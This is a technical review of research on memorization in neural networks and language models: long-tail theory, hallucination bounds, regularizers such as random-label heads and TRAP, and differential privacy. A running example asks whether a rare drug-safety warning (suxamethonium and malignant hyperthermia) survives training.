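The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. The conditions they consider most important are that an example contains both useful and irrelevant information and that the learner cannot tell which is which. A hospital note about a rare drug reaction meets the first condition, since it may record the patient's age, the ward and the date alongside the family history. It may not meet the second, because a model trained on a lot of other medical text has evidence that family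 history can affect a drug's safety and that the day of the week does not.

### One example against fifty

Both tasks require memorization because some subpopulations appear only once in the training data. With enough examples of every subpopulation, the learner can average out the noise and store less. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu work out how fast the need for storage falls as the number of examples grows.

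In their simplest problem, a learner has to decide whether a new case belongs to a particular cluster or to the general background. Each case is a list of d numbers. Background cases are random noise around zero, and cases from the cluster lean slightly towards a hidden centre. The lean is too weak to show in any one number, but over all d numbers it adds up, so a learner can reach an error of 1% or less from one example. For any learner with an error rate fixed below one half, n examples from the cluster require

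$$\text{excess memorization}\;\geq\;\text{constant}\times\frac{d}{n}\ \text{bits}$$

"Excess" means the count includes only information specific to the training examples, not what the model has learned about the hidden centre.

A model can learn about future cases only through its training cases, and any two cases in the cluster have little in common. Each bit the model stores about its training data provides only about n/d of a bit about a new case. Classifying the new case takes roughly one bit about it, so the model must store about d/n bits about the training data. When n is at most on the order of √d, a simple method comes close to this minimum by averaging the examples and keeping only the first d/n or so numbers of the average.

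Suppose a warning's subpopulation behaves like this cluster and each record contains 10,000 numbers. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a model trained on one record with the warning must store about 10,000 bits of incidental detail. A model trained on fifty such records needs to store only about 200 bits in total, or four per record, so it can learn the warning while keeping little about any one patient.

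But the fifty records have to be independent. Fifty copies of one patient's note share the same incidental details, which averaging can't remove, so for this purpose they count as one example. The number of times a warning appears in a training set can therefore be misleading.

How quickly the storage requirement falls as the number of examples, n, grows also depends on the problem. In a version with yes/no features, the requirement falls as d/n at first and almost disappears once n passes about √d log d. In the clustering task from Brown and colleagues, it falls as d/2²ⁿ, so each additional example cuts it by a factor of four, although the theorem covers only values of n up to a small multiple of log d. Real medical text need not follow any of these rates. The downward trend is probably more reliable than the specific rates, because more independent examples make it easier to separate what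 a group shares from what is peculiar to one member.

### Combining features that each appeared once

*Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that a memorized example can be useful for more than future cases of the same kind if the model can combine what it learned from different examples.

The theory covers a linear model, which predicts a number by adding up a contribution from each feature present. A few features are common and most are rare. Their frequencies follow a power law, with the i-th most common feature having a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. Each example contains only a few features, and there are far more possible features than training examples. Among the models that fit the training data as closely as possible, the method picks the one with the smallest weights.

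The learner can work out the contributions of common features first, because enough examples contain only common features. If an example's value is 7 and its common features account for 5, a single rare feature must contribute the other 2. This works when most examples contain at most one rare feature. When there is no noise and α is above 1, the learner recovers the exact contribution of almost every rare feature it saw, including most of those it saw only once. It can then add the contributions of two such features in a new case, even if they never appeared together in training.

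With noise in the training values, the theorem requires α above 2, so that rare features seldom coincide. Each rare feature in a new case then adds an error of at most about

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\ln d}{m}$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of possible features and m is the number of training examples containing that feature. The bound is fifty times lower for a feature seen fifty times than for one seen once. For a feature seen once, the method reproduces the training value of its example exactly, noise included.

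Zhou and colleagues also tried neural networks. Each input was a set of three images, and the network had to predict the sum of the values they stood for. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but the researchers added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and gave each one a value from 0 to 9. Each character appeared once in the training data. Each test input contained two of these characters, a combination that never appeared in training. The researchers compared networks trained with a weight decay of 0.5 to networks trained without weight decay, which is a regularizer that pulls weights towards zero.

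| How the network combines the images | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each image separately, then adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, then applies a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, then applies a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the three images from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Training loss stayed below about 0.05 in every case, so a developer who watched only that figure would have missed most of the damage. The network in the last row also fitted its training data closely but still could not combine the parts, which shows that memorization is not sufficient. The test used the same character images as training, so it measured recombination rather than recognition of new drawings. A separate experiment, in which the digit 9 was rare, used unseen drawings of that digit. The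 networks that processed each image separately again did well, and the one that mixed the images did much worse.

This makes rare facts more valuable in safety cases. A contraindication for a condition that affects one patient in 10,000 also matters when the patient has a second unusual condition, and no dataset will contain every such combination. But the theory assumes that contributions add up, so it doesn't cover two drugs that are each safe alone but dangerous together. Zhou and colleagues note that memorization can hurt when a rare feature is mislabeled or spuriously correlated with something else. An error learned from one record would then affect every combination that includes that feature.

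### Facts that appear once and facts that never appear

A model cannot infer a fact by combining others if the fact is absent from its training data and no other facts imply it. In such cases, language models often hallucinate, meaning they produce a plausible falsehood. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connects the rate of these errors to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training.

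The argument relies on the Good–Turing estimate, which ties that share to the facts missing from the data. A calibrated model's probabilities match actual frequencies, so it gives new statements about as much total probability as new facts have in real text. If the model cannot tell true new statements from false ones, and far more of them are false, nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document contains at most one fact, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

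*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, extends the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others. With probability at least 99%, the error rate of a model trained on N examples satisfies

$$\text{error}\;\geq\;\text{singleton rate}-\frac{2}{\text{number of wrong answers}}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\text{miscalibration}$$

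The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. The lower bound on a calibrated model's error rate depends on the singleton rate and on the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear once, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong. The bound is nearly tight, because some calibrated learner has an error rate close to the singleton rate.

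The errors in this bound concern people whose birthdays the model never saw, not the singletons, so a model could memorize every birthday it saw and still have this error rate. Feldman's theorem instead gives the extra error from failing to fit singletons.

The bound is also uninformative for some kinds of warning. A question with two possible answers, "suitable" and "do not give", has only one wrong answer, so the second term equals 2 and the bound falls below zero. The bound is informative for questions with many possible answers, such as a dose or a batch number. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an empirical study of the earlier bound, found that the effects of the singleton rate and of miscalibration varied considerably with the model and the data. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what drives errors than for predicting the error rate.

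A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids all of these errors, but it is badly calibrated because real text contains answers. Training on next-word prediction pushes a model towards calibration, so the bound applies mainly to models before further training. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. Kalai and co-authors examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model how confident it should be to give an answer. At a 90% threshold, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, also argue that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing.

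Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that, under the same assumption about unseen statements, a model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, even if it gives up calibration. They also prove that more training data alone cannot prevent this. According to *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), even when the data contain every true fact, a model with limited memory that stores scattered random facts will tend to accept many false statements as true. For arbitrary drug warnings, that would mean false alarms about safe drugs.

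### Warnings that follow from general knowledge

All of these results apply only when some facts cannot be predicted from the rest of the data. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary and contrast them with systematic facts, which follow from rules. A model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair, and there is no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong. Many facts lie in between. What a person ate for lunch last Tuesday is usually arbitrary, but it is predictable if the person eats the same lunch every day.

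The same distinction applies to Feldman's argument. If the other records lead a model to the right label for an example 95% of the time, the example's memorization score cannot exceed 0.05, and a method that caps the score at 0.5 does it no harm. But this holds only when the other records lead to the right label. For the patient with a family history of malignant hyperthermia, thousands of routine records lead a model to the confident but wrong answer "suitable".

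Susceptibility to malignant hyperthermia is inherited, and suxamethonium can trigger the reaction. A model that learns both facts and combines them can infer the suxamethonium warning without storing it separately. Knowing that rocuronium is not a trigger also lets the model identify the false warning, which it could not do from counts alone.

A model can't reliably infer from drug class which drugs trigger malignant hyperthermia. Suxamethonium and rocuronium are both muscle relaxants, but only suxamethonium is a trigger, so reasoning by class would wrongly extend its warning to rocuronium. It would also miss the potent inhaled anaesthetics, which are triggers but belong to a different class. The model needs to know which specific drugs are triggers, and it may have to memorize this if few documents mention it.

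Other warnings contain information that nobody could infer. For example, a hospital notice might report that one batch of suxamethonium was stored incorrectly and must not be used.

| Warning | What general knowledge can supply | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Family history of malignant hyperthermia: do not give suxamethonium | The conclusion, if the model has learned that susceptibility is inherited and that the drug is a trigger | No record of this particular pairing |
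| Suxamethonium can trigger malignant hyperthermia | Perhaps a partial indication from pharmacology | Evidence about this drug |
| Do not use this batch | That doctors should not use spoiled drugs | The batch number |

Inference can greatly reduce the number of facts a model must memorize, though it still has to memorize some. For example, 200 conditions and 500 drugs form 100,000 possible pairings. If each condition and each drug had one relevant mechanism, 700 facts and a rule for matching them would cover every pairing. Many of those facts would also appear in several contexts, so fewer would be singletons.

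Whether a particular model makes the inference has to be tested. The network that mixed its three images had all the necessary parts and still could not combine them. As with the memorization score, this can be done by training the model without the record and checking whether it still gives the warning. If it does, the model can infer the warning, and discouraging memorization of the record should do little harm as long as the model keeps the facts behind the inference.

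Partial knowledge can instead make memorization more worthwhile. In the earlier example of 10,000 combinations of drug and condition, 1% of them dangerous, 198 false warnings outnumbered 98 correct ones, so the learner with the best average accuracy ignored them all. Now suppose that general pharmacology marks 90% of the dangerous combinations as suspicious, along with 5% of the safe ones, and that mistakes in the records are unrelated to these marks. A suspicious combination with no record has only a 15% chance of being dangerous, so pharmacology alone does not justify a warning. But among the recorded warnings about suspicious combinations, about 88 are correct and 10 are false, so the best learner memorizes them. Of the remaining warnings, about 10 are correct and 188 are false, and pharmacology gives no reason to expect the correct ones, so the best learner still ignores them all.

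## Experiments that remove memorized examples or penalize memorization

If Feldman's argument is right, a model should get worse at rare cases when it is trained without the examples whose labels it would otherwise memorize, or when its training stops it from memorizing them. In experiments, removing memorized examples lowers accuracy, though only modestly on average. Penalizing memorization raises accuracy on some datasets and lowers it on others, with the clearest losses in categories that have few examples.

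### Scoring every example with a few thousand models

Computing exact memorization scores for a dataset of 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs, according to *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Feldman and Zhang avoided this by training each model on a random 70% of the data. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of two simpler datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes).

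Each ImageNet training photograph is in the training data of about 1,400 of the 2,000 models. Its memorization score is the share of those models that predict its training label, minus the share of the other 600 or so that do. With these numbers of models, chance error in a score has a standard deviation of at most about 0.025. The same models also give an influence score for each pair of training and test images, which is the increase in accuracy on the test image when the training image is in the data.

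Images with memorization scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class. Those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled, so the memorized group included both examples a developer would want to keep and examples they would want to drop.

### Removing a third of ImageNet

Feldman and Zhang removed the roughly 32% of ImageNet's training photographs that had a memorization score of 0.3 or more, then retrained. Accuracy on new images fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed a random 32%.

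Removing memorized photographs lowered accuracy more than removing randomly chosen ones. Feldman and Zhang suggest this is probably because most randomly chosen photographs are easy, so a network can do without them. The result suggests that memorized examples are not mostly bad data, since removing bad data should lower accuracy only slightly or even raise it.

The 0.8-point gap probably understates the value of correct memorized examples. Removing a random 32% of the dataset also removes about 32% of the memorized photographs, so both training sets lost some of them. The memorized group also includes mislabeled photographs, and removing those may have offset some of the harm from removing correct ones.

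But the experiment measures the value of the photographs, not just the value of memorizing their labels. A network trained without a photograph also misses whatever it would have learned from it about shapes and textures in general. It might lose less accuracy if it kept the photograph but could not memorize the label. The average also doesn't show where the extra errors fell. They would support the long-tail theory if they were concentrated on unusual images, but not if they were spread thinly over ordinary ones.

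### Test images that depend on one photograph

Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. They kept a pair if the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
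| Different test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On ImageNet, 89% of the strongly influenced test images depended on a single training photograph. Feldman's theory describes this situation, where one example represents a whole subpopulation. MNIST has very few such images because handwritten digits vary little and each digit has thousands of examples.

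Feldman and Zhang then removed every CIFAR-100 training image that belonged to a pair, at most 1,015 images or 2% of the training set. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 influenced test images it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The loss was bound to be somewhat concentrated on those test images, since they had picked the training images for their effect on them. Accuracy on the other 9,112 test images barely changed, which is more informative.

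Some pairs are artefacts of how people collected the photographs. Where the influence was above 0.4, the images were nearly always close copies or came from the same series of photographs, and a hospital cannot count on new patients resembling earlier ones that closely. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking things photographed separately. So for images, a memorized label does carry over to other members of the subpopulation, which is the coupling that Feldman's proof has to assume.

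### The same test on text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test with DistilBERT, a small language model, on three tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. They used the gradients of one trained model to estimate how much less probable an example's label would become if the example counted slightly less in training, which avoided training thousands of models.

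On the film reviews, removing the 30% of training sentences with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for removing a random 30%. The gap is small in absolute terms, about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences, averaged over five rounds of retraining. Results on the other two tasks went in the same direction.

The study is more useful for showing that the memorized sentences tended to be atypical. Zheng and Jiang used the review dataset's labels for individual phrases to measure how typical each sentence was. In the most memorized tenth of the negative reviews, about 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 15% in the least memorized tenth. One of the most memorized reviews praised a film's "tremendous promise" before condemning the film. When they traced the memorization scores to single words, they found that the model had mostly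 memorized words that pointed towards the wrong answer.

A rare warning has the same structure, since most of the data points towards the usual answer. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, one highly memorized example required the model to treat an iPod as an mp3 player, a pairing that occurred only once in the training data. This example is harmless, but it fits this report's definition of a rare correct case.

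### Random labels and the case against memorization

To limit memorization, developers more often regularize training than change the data, and they seldom remove unusual examples one by one. An influential early experiment suggested that regularization does very little harm.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using either the true labels or random ones. They tested several regularizers at many strengths. Random labels follow no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. Some regularizers sharply lowered accuracy on the random labels but had little effect on how well networks trained on the true labels classified new images. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, worked best, especially when combined with training on images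 altered to fool the network.

The experiments also showed that networks learn simple patterns first. When some training labels were random, accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted its training data, then declined as the network fitted the random labels.

Arpit and colleagues conclude only that regularization can slow the memorization of noise without much effect on learning from real data. Feldman and Zhang took this work to be making the broader argument that memorization is not necessary for learning. Even the narrower conclusion seems to conflict with the removal experiments, because hindering memorization should do harm wherever memorization is useful.

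Feldman and Zhang reply that the regularized networks still memorized a lot, fitting a significant fraction of the random labels and nearly all of the true ones. As a rough example, suppose a regularizer cuts the number of labels a network can memorize from 50,000 to 25,000. If the real dataset has only 10,000 images whose labels the network must memorize, it can still memorize all of them, and accuracy on new images need not fall.

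The reply shows that the experiment leaves open whether memorization is necessary. Arpit and colleagues compared only average accuracy, so the reply doesn't show that the regularized networks still learned the unusual images. CIFAR-10 is also a forgiving test because it has 5,000 training images per class, ten times as many as CIFAR-100, so fewer of its images are likely to be the only one of their kind.

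### A penalty aimed at memorization itself

Becker, Konrad and colleagues designed a regularizer that acts on memorization more directly, in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. In addition to its real class, they give each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs one of 100,000 arbitrary labels, which stays fixed throughout training. A small extra output layer, the random-label head, is trained to predict this label from the network's final internal representation of the photograph. Because the label is unrelated to the picture, the head can predict it accurately only if the representation contains details that identify the individual photograph.

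Without any penalty, the head got about 70% of the arbitrary labels right, even though the rest of the network had trained only on real classes. This percentage, the random-label accuracy, serves as a measure of memorization that needs one training run instead of thousands. To turn it into a regularizer, the researchers add a penalty to the loss that trains the rest of the network:

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}}=-\lambda\,\log(1-\hat p)$$

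p̂ is the probability that the head assigns to the photograph's arbitrary label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm contributes 0.69 when p̂ is 0.5 and 4.6 when p̂ is 0.99. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would reward the head's correct answers.) The head keeps learning to recognize photographs while the rest of the network learns to make them harder to recognize.

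| Training data | Effect of the penalty on accuracy on new data |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | Rises by 1.5 points at the best strength, to 68.5% |
| Small random subsets of ImageNet | No gain |
| ImageNet with wrong labels added | Rises substantially |
| CIFAR-100 | Falls, even at low strengths |
| ImageNet-LT, classes with fewer than about 80 images | The network fails to learn these classes |
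| ImageNet-LT, larger classes | Sometimes rises, sometimes not |
| Yahoo! Answers, a text dataset | No gain |

The gain on full ImageNet seems to come from reduced memorization. When Becker and colleagues reshuffled the arbitrary labels on every pass through the data, so that the head could not learn them, the gain disappeared.

More surprisingly, the penalty on memorization did not help at all on the subsets. Networks memorize more when they have less data, so the penalty might have been expected to help most there. Becker and colleagues suggest that the features shared by a class's examples are mostly characteristic of the class when there are many examples, so a network does well to rely on them, but may be accidents of the sample when there are few. If all three patients with a rare condition in a dataset happen to be over seventy, a model that cannot use the details of individual patients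 may learn to identify the condition by old age instead.

On CIFAR-100, penalizing memorization lowered accuracy on new images but did not change accuracy on the training data. A second type of network gave the same result, so the cause is probably the dataset. Part of the drop is an artefact, because CIFAR-100's test set contains near copies of training images, which a network can classify more easily if it has memorized the originals. The penalty lowered accuracy less on a version of the dataset without those copies.

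The ImageNet-LT experiment is the most directly relevant to rare correct examples. This dataset has a long tail, created by removing training images from many ImageNet classes, and an unchanged test set. Under the penalty, the network did not learn classes with fewer than about 80 images, so the damage extended far beyond singletons. However, Li and colleagues distinguish class imbalance from atypical examples, and this experiment concerns rare classes. It did not measure how the penalty affected unusual photographs within common classes.

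Becker and colleagues ran the ImageNet-LT test at only one penalty strength, 100,000, and the small classes disappeared. That strength is ten times the best one for ordinary ImageNet, and a milder penalty might have spared more of the small classes. But 100,000 was also the best strength when 10% of ImageNet's labels were wrong. A developer whose dataset had both wrong labels and small classes, and who chose the strength by average accuracy, could therefore lose the small classes without noticing.

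### Memorization that moves to earlier layers

Much of the memorization moved to earlier layers, so the gain on full ImageNet does not show that a network is better off without memorization. Becker and colleagues attached a random-label head to each of the network's 12 layers and applied the penalty only at the last one. Random-label accuracy collapsed at the last layer and fell in the two layers before it, but in layers 2 to 6 it was higher than without the penalty.

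The ability to classify images also moved to earlier layers. With the penalty, layers 10 and 11 predicted the classes of new images better than layer 12. Becker and colleagues suspect that the network converts details of individual photographs into class information early on, leaving little of that detail for the last head to detect.

They then applied the penalty at all 12 layers. Random-label accuracy fell at every layer, but accuracy on new images no longer improved, and heads placed inside the layers still detected some memorization in the last four. In the text model, by contrast, a penalty on the last layer reduced memorization in every layer, but accuracy did not improve.

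An experiment by Feldman and Zhang also suggests that memorization occurs mostly in the earlier layers. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on random 70% subsets. Only 38 training images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers already placed unusual images close to others of their class, so the last layer had almost nothing to memorize. A developer who checked for memorization only in the last layer could miss most of it.

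### Two measures that disagree

Becker and colleagues compared each CIFAR-100 image's random-label accuracy with its score from Feldman and Zhang and found almost no correlation (0.08). Each group had found its own measure stable when repeated, so noise does not explain the disagreement.

They argue that Feldman and Zhang's score misses some memorization because it measures whether a network can infer a label from the rest of the data. If two photographs are nearly identical to each other and unlike anything else, a network may memorize both. But if one is missing, the network can infer its label from the other, so an exact score for either would be close to zero. In Feldman and Zhang's procedure, about 70% of the models trained without the first photograph would still be trained on the second, so the score would be about 0.3 at most.

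Scoring examples individually can miss safety warnings that appear more than once. If a hospital copies a warning from one document into another, each copy gets a low score, so a developer who used the scores to list the records a model depends on would leave both out. Deleting both copies would still lose the warning. One remedy is to score near copies together as a single example.

Random-label accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even for an ordinary photograph if the representation contains identifying details that the network does not need to classify the image. Feldman and Zhang's score estimates whether a model would get a case wrong without a particular record, which is usually what someone needs to know before removing that record.

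### Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing

Most developers use older and simpler regularizers. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024), a forerunner of Becker and colleagues' work, reports that dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (training a network to be slightly less than certain of every label) each lowered random-label accuracy. In Becker and colleagues' tests on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, all three reduced memorization, and strong weight decay brought training accuracy on the wrong labels close to zero. The improvements on new images were similar to those from the random-label penalty.

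These tests show that ordinary regularizers suppress errors, but none broke the results down by how rare an image was, so they don't show what else the regularizers suppress. The closest evidence is Zhou and colleagues' experiment, in which weight decay made several networks much worse at combining characters that each appeared once in training.

Language models may respond less to general-purpose regularizers. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent a language model from memorizing private details in student essays, job applications and clinical cases during fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Most of the general-purpose regularizers they tried, including dropout and weight decay, barely reduced memorization at any strength in the usual range. Such methods respond to a large gradient, a high loss or a confident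 prediction, any of which can come from a detail unique to one record or from a difficult pattern that many records share.

### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training when the loss on a separate validation set stops falling. Networks tend to learn common patterns first, so stopping then should let them learn those patterns without the details of single examples, whether those details are true or false. In experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, early stopping prevented much of the memorization. When they trained past that point, memorization kept rising until they had trained for roughly ten times as many epochs (passes through the data).

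But validation loss is an average, so the majority of the data determines it. To show the effect, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 job applications. Most of the examples asked the model to copy details from the text. Others, as few as 1% in one mixture, asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could answer only by memorizing.

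When they trained on those twenty examples alone, validation loss was lowest after one epoch, because there was nothing general to learn. In the mixture, the copying task kept improving for about ten epochs on average, and each epoch gave the model another chance to memorize the twenty numbers. After training on the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model produced the exact number about seven times as often as after training on the twenty alone, and a 160-million-parameter model about twice as often. The effect varied a lot between runs. In three runs of the smaller model, validation loss was lowest after 4, 8 and 19 epochs. When the minority made up 5% or 10% of the data, the mixture made no difference.

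The effect did not appear in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters trained on related mixtures, where the minority examples were medical cases. These models learned the majority task within one or two epochs, so training ended before the rare examples had been repeated many times.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues treat the rare items as secrets, so they regard every extra epoch as further leakage, but a model needs those extra epochs to retain a rare correct warning. The number of repetitions depends on how long the other 99% of the data takes to learn, not on whether the rare record is true or important. If a large model learns the routine records quickly, training may stop before it has memorized a warning. Validation loss would not show this unless the validation set included similar patients.

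Another of their experiments supports the point that a model doesn't need to memorize what it can infer. A hidden rule determined each applicant's portal number from other details in the text. When the rule was simple, the models learned it and had memorized almost nothing by the time validation loss was lowest, but they memorized the numbers when the rule was too hard to find.

### A penalty that compares two halves of the data

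Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also propose a regularizer, TRAP, that handles the rare minority much more precisely. They split the data at random into two halves and train a reference model on one half. While they train the main model on the other half, they add a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word):

$$w\cdot\max\bigl(0,\ \log p-\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr)$$

p is the probability that the main model gives to the correct token, p_ref is the reference model's probability for the same token, and w is the strength. If the main model gives a number 50% and the reference model gives it 1%, the difference is 3.9. At w = 1, the penalty exactly cancels the push to learn such a token any better. Patterns that occur in both halves raise both probabilities, so the penalty leaves them almost untouched.

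In the mixture with twenty secret numbers, TRAP reduced memorization to nearly the level of an untrained model while barely raising average loss. The method did not require anyone to mark which tokens were private.

For privacy, this is a clear improvement over general-purpose regularizers. But under the formula, a warning that appears in only one record would be lost completely. If the record is in the reference half, the main model is never trained on it. If it is in the main half, the reference model has no basis for predicting the warning, so the penalty applies to it as it would to a secret. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test this, but their method does not account for whether text is true or important.

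The chance that a warning appears in both halves rises quickly with repetition, from 50% for two independent records to 94% for five. The reference model must still learn the warning from its own copies before it can protect the warning in the main model.

### How language models hold rare sequences

These fine-tuning experiments train a model on the same small dataset several times. In pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text, a rare passage may appear only once or a few times. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examined how models retain such passages, using Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and versions saved throughout training.

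They studied verbatim memorization, counting a sequence as memorized if the finished model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They compared 32 memorized sequences that occurred at most five times in the training data with 32 that occurred more often, and added two groups of the same size that the model had not memorized. They left out code and repetitive text, which a model can often reconstruct without having stored it.

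For each sequence, they worked out which direction the model's parameters would have to move to predict it better, then measured how well the changes made by training agreed with that direction. A value of 1 means full agreement, 0 means the changes neither help nor hurt the prediction, and a negative value means they make it worse.

Training on a memorized sequence moved the parameters in a more helpful direction than training on an unmemorized one. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, agreement with the helpful direction was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorized sequences, about 0.25 for rare memorized ones and about 0.18 for unmemorized ones.

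The effect of all the other training data was different. For frequent memorized sequences, the agreement became negative early and kept falling. Other text and weight decay constantly overwrote these sequences, which survived because they were repeated. For rare memorized sequences, the agreement stayed around zero. Other training barely affected them, so they lasted without repetition. The interference from other training was weaker in larger models.

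The finding suggests that a passage seen once will not necessarily be overwritten soon. However, Eichin and colleagues chose sequences that the finished model could reproduce, so their results describe the rare sequences that survived, not how likely a rare sequence is to survive. Rare sequences that the model had not memorized also had near-zero agreement with other training, so a lack of interference is not enough for a sequence to survive. The model must also learn it strongly when it appears. The measurements are partly simulated, because the researchers inserted the sequences into sample batches at saved versions of the model and had to estimate some missing training details.

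The timing complicates the case for early stopping. By step 10,000, in the first tenth of training, the 1-billion-parameter model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences. Its basic grasp of grammar levelled off at about the same point. In pretraining, then, the model memorizes text while it is still learning general patterns, so there may be no point at which stopping would keep the patterns without the memorized text.

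A model might also forget a rare safety warning more easily than the sequences in this study. Most training text is unrelated to an obscure passage and doesn't weaken the model's memory of it, but thousands of routine records that recommend suxamethonium push the model towards the opposite of a warning against it. Eichin and colleagues did not test sequences that the rest of the data contradicts.

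## Differential privacy and accuracy on rare cases

Ordinary regularizers discourage memorization but don't guarantee anything about a particular record. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any one record can influence the trained model, so developers consider it for models trained on medical notes or private messages. The limit also applies to a record that contains the only copy of a correct warning. Whether the model learns a warning depends on epsilon, how many records contain it, and the training method, which can reduce accuracy more than the guarantee requires.

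### The guarantee

A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in E]\;\leq\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in E]+\delta$$

The differential privacy bound applies to any behaviour of the trained model, including its answer about one patient. Suppose models trained without the suxamethonium warning answer "do not give" 5% of the time for a patient with a family history of malignant hyperthermia. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, models trained with the warning can give that answer at most 13.6% of the time (5% × e¹). With ε = 3, this limit rises to 100%, so the guarantee no longer prevents the model from learning the warning. Feldman's limit on private learners uses the same inequality.

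### One step of DP-SGD

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the standard way to give a neural network this guarantee. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the change to the model's parameters that would reduce the error on that example most quickly. It then moves the parameters a small distance along the average gradient.

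DP-SGD clips gradients, shortening any that are longer than a limit C to length C. It then adds random noise to their sum, with a standard deviation of σC in every direction, where σ is called the noise multiplier.

Suppose a model trains on 10,000 records in batches of 100, with C = 1 and σ = 1. One batch holds 99 routine records and the suxamethonium warning. The routine gradients each have length 1 and all point the same way. The warning's gradient has length 12, because the model is badly wrong about that patient, and it points in an unrelated direction.

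| | Routine direction | Warning's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Push before clipping | 99 | 12 |
| Push after clipping | 99 | 1 |
| Typical noise in this step | 1 | 1 |
| Total push after one pass through the data | 9,999 | 1 |
| Typical total noise after one pass | 10 | 10 |

In this step, the warning's contribution to the update is no larger than the typical noise. Over the whole pass, it is ten times smaller than the accumulated noise, because noise is added in all 100 steps and the warning appears in only one. A higher clipping limit doesn't help, because the noise grows with it. Setting C = 12 lets the warning's whole gradient through but also makes the noise twelve times larger.

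More passes help slowly. After 25 passes the warning has pushed 25 times against noise of about 50. In general, the ratio of push to noise for a single record is

$$\frac{B\sqrt{T}}{\sigma N}$$

for batches of B records, a dataset of N records and T training steps. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, give this same expression as a rough estimate of ε for DP-SGD. So the noise that hides a record from an attacker hides it from the model to about the same degree. The calculation is simplified, since real gradients change direction and shrink as the model learns.

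### Why several records fare better than one

If ten patients' records carry the warning, their gradients add up to ten times the push against the same noise. The guarantee weakens to match, which is why Feldman's bound loosened with repetition. The general property is group privacy. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, states the standard version for two datasets that differ in k records:

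$$\Pr[A(S')\in E]\;\leq\;e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S)\in E]+\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

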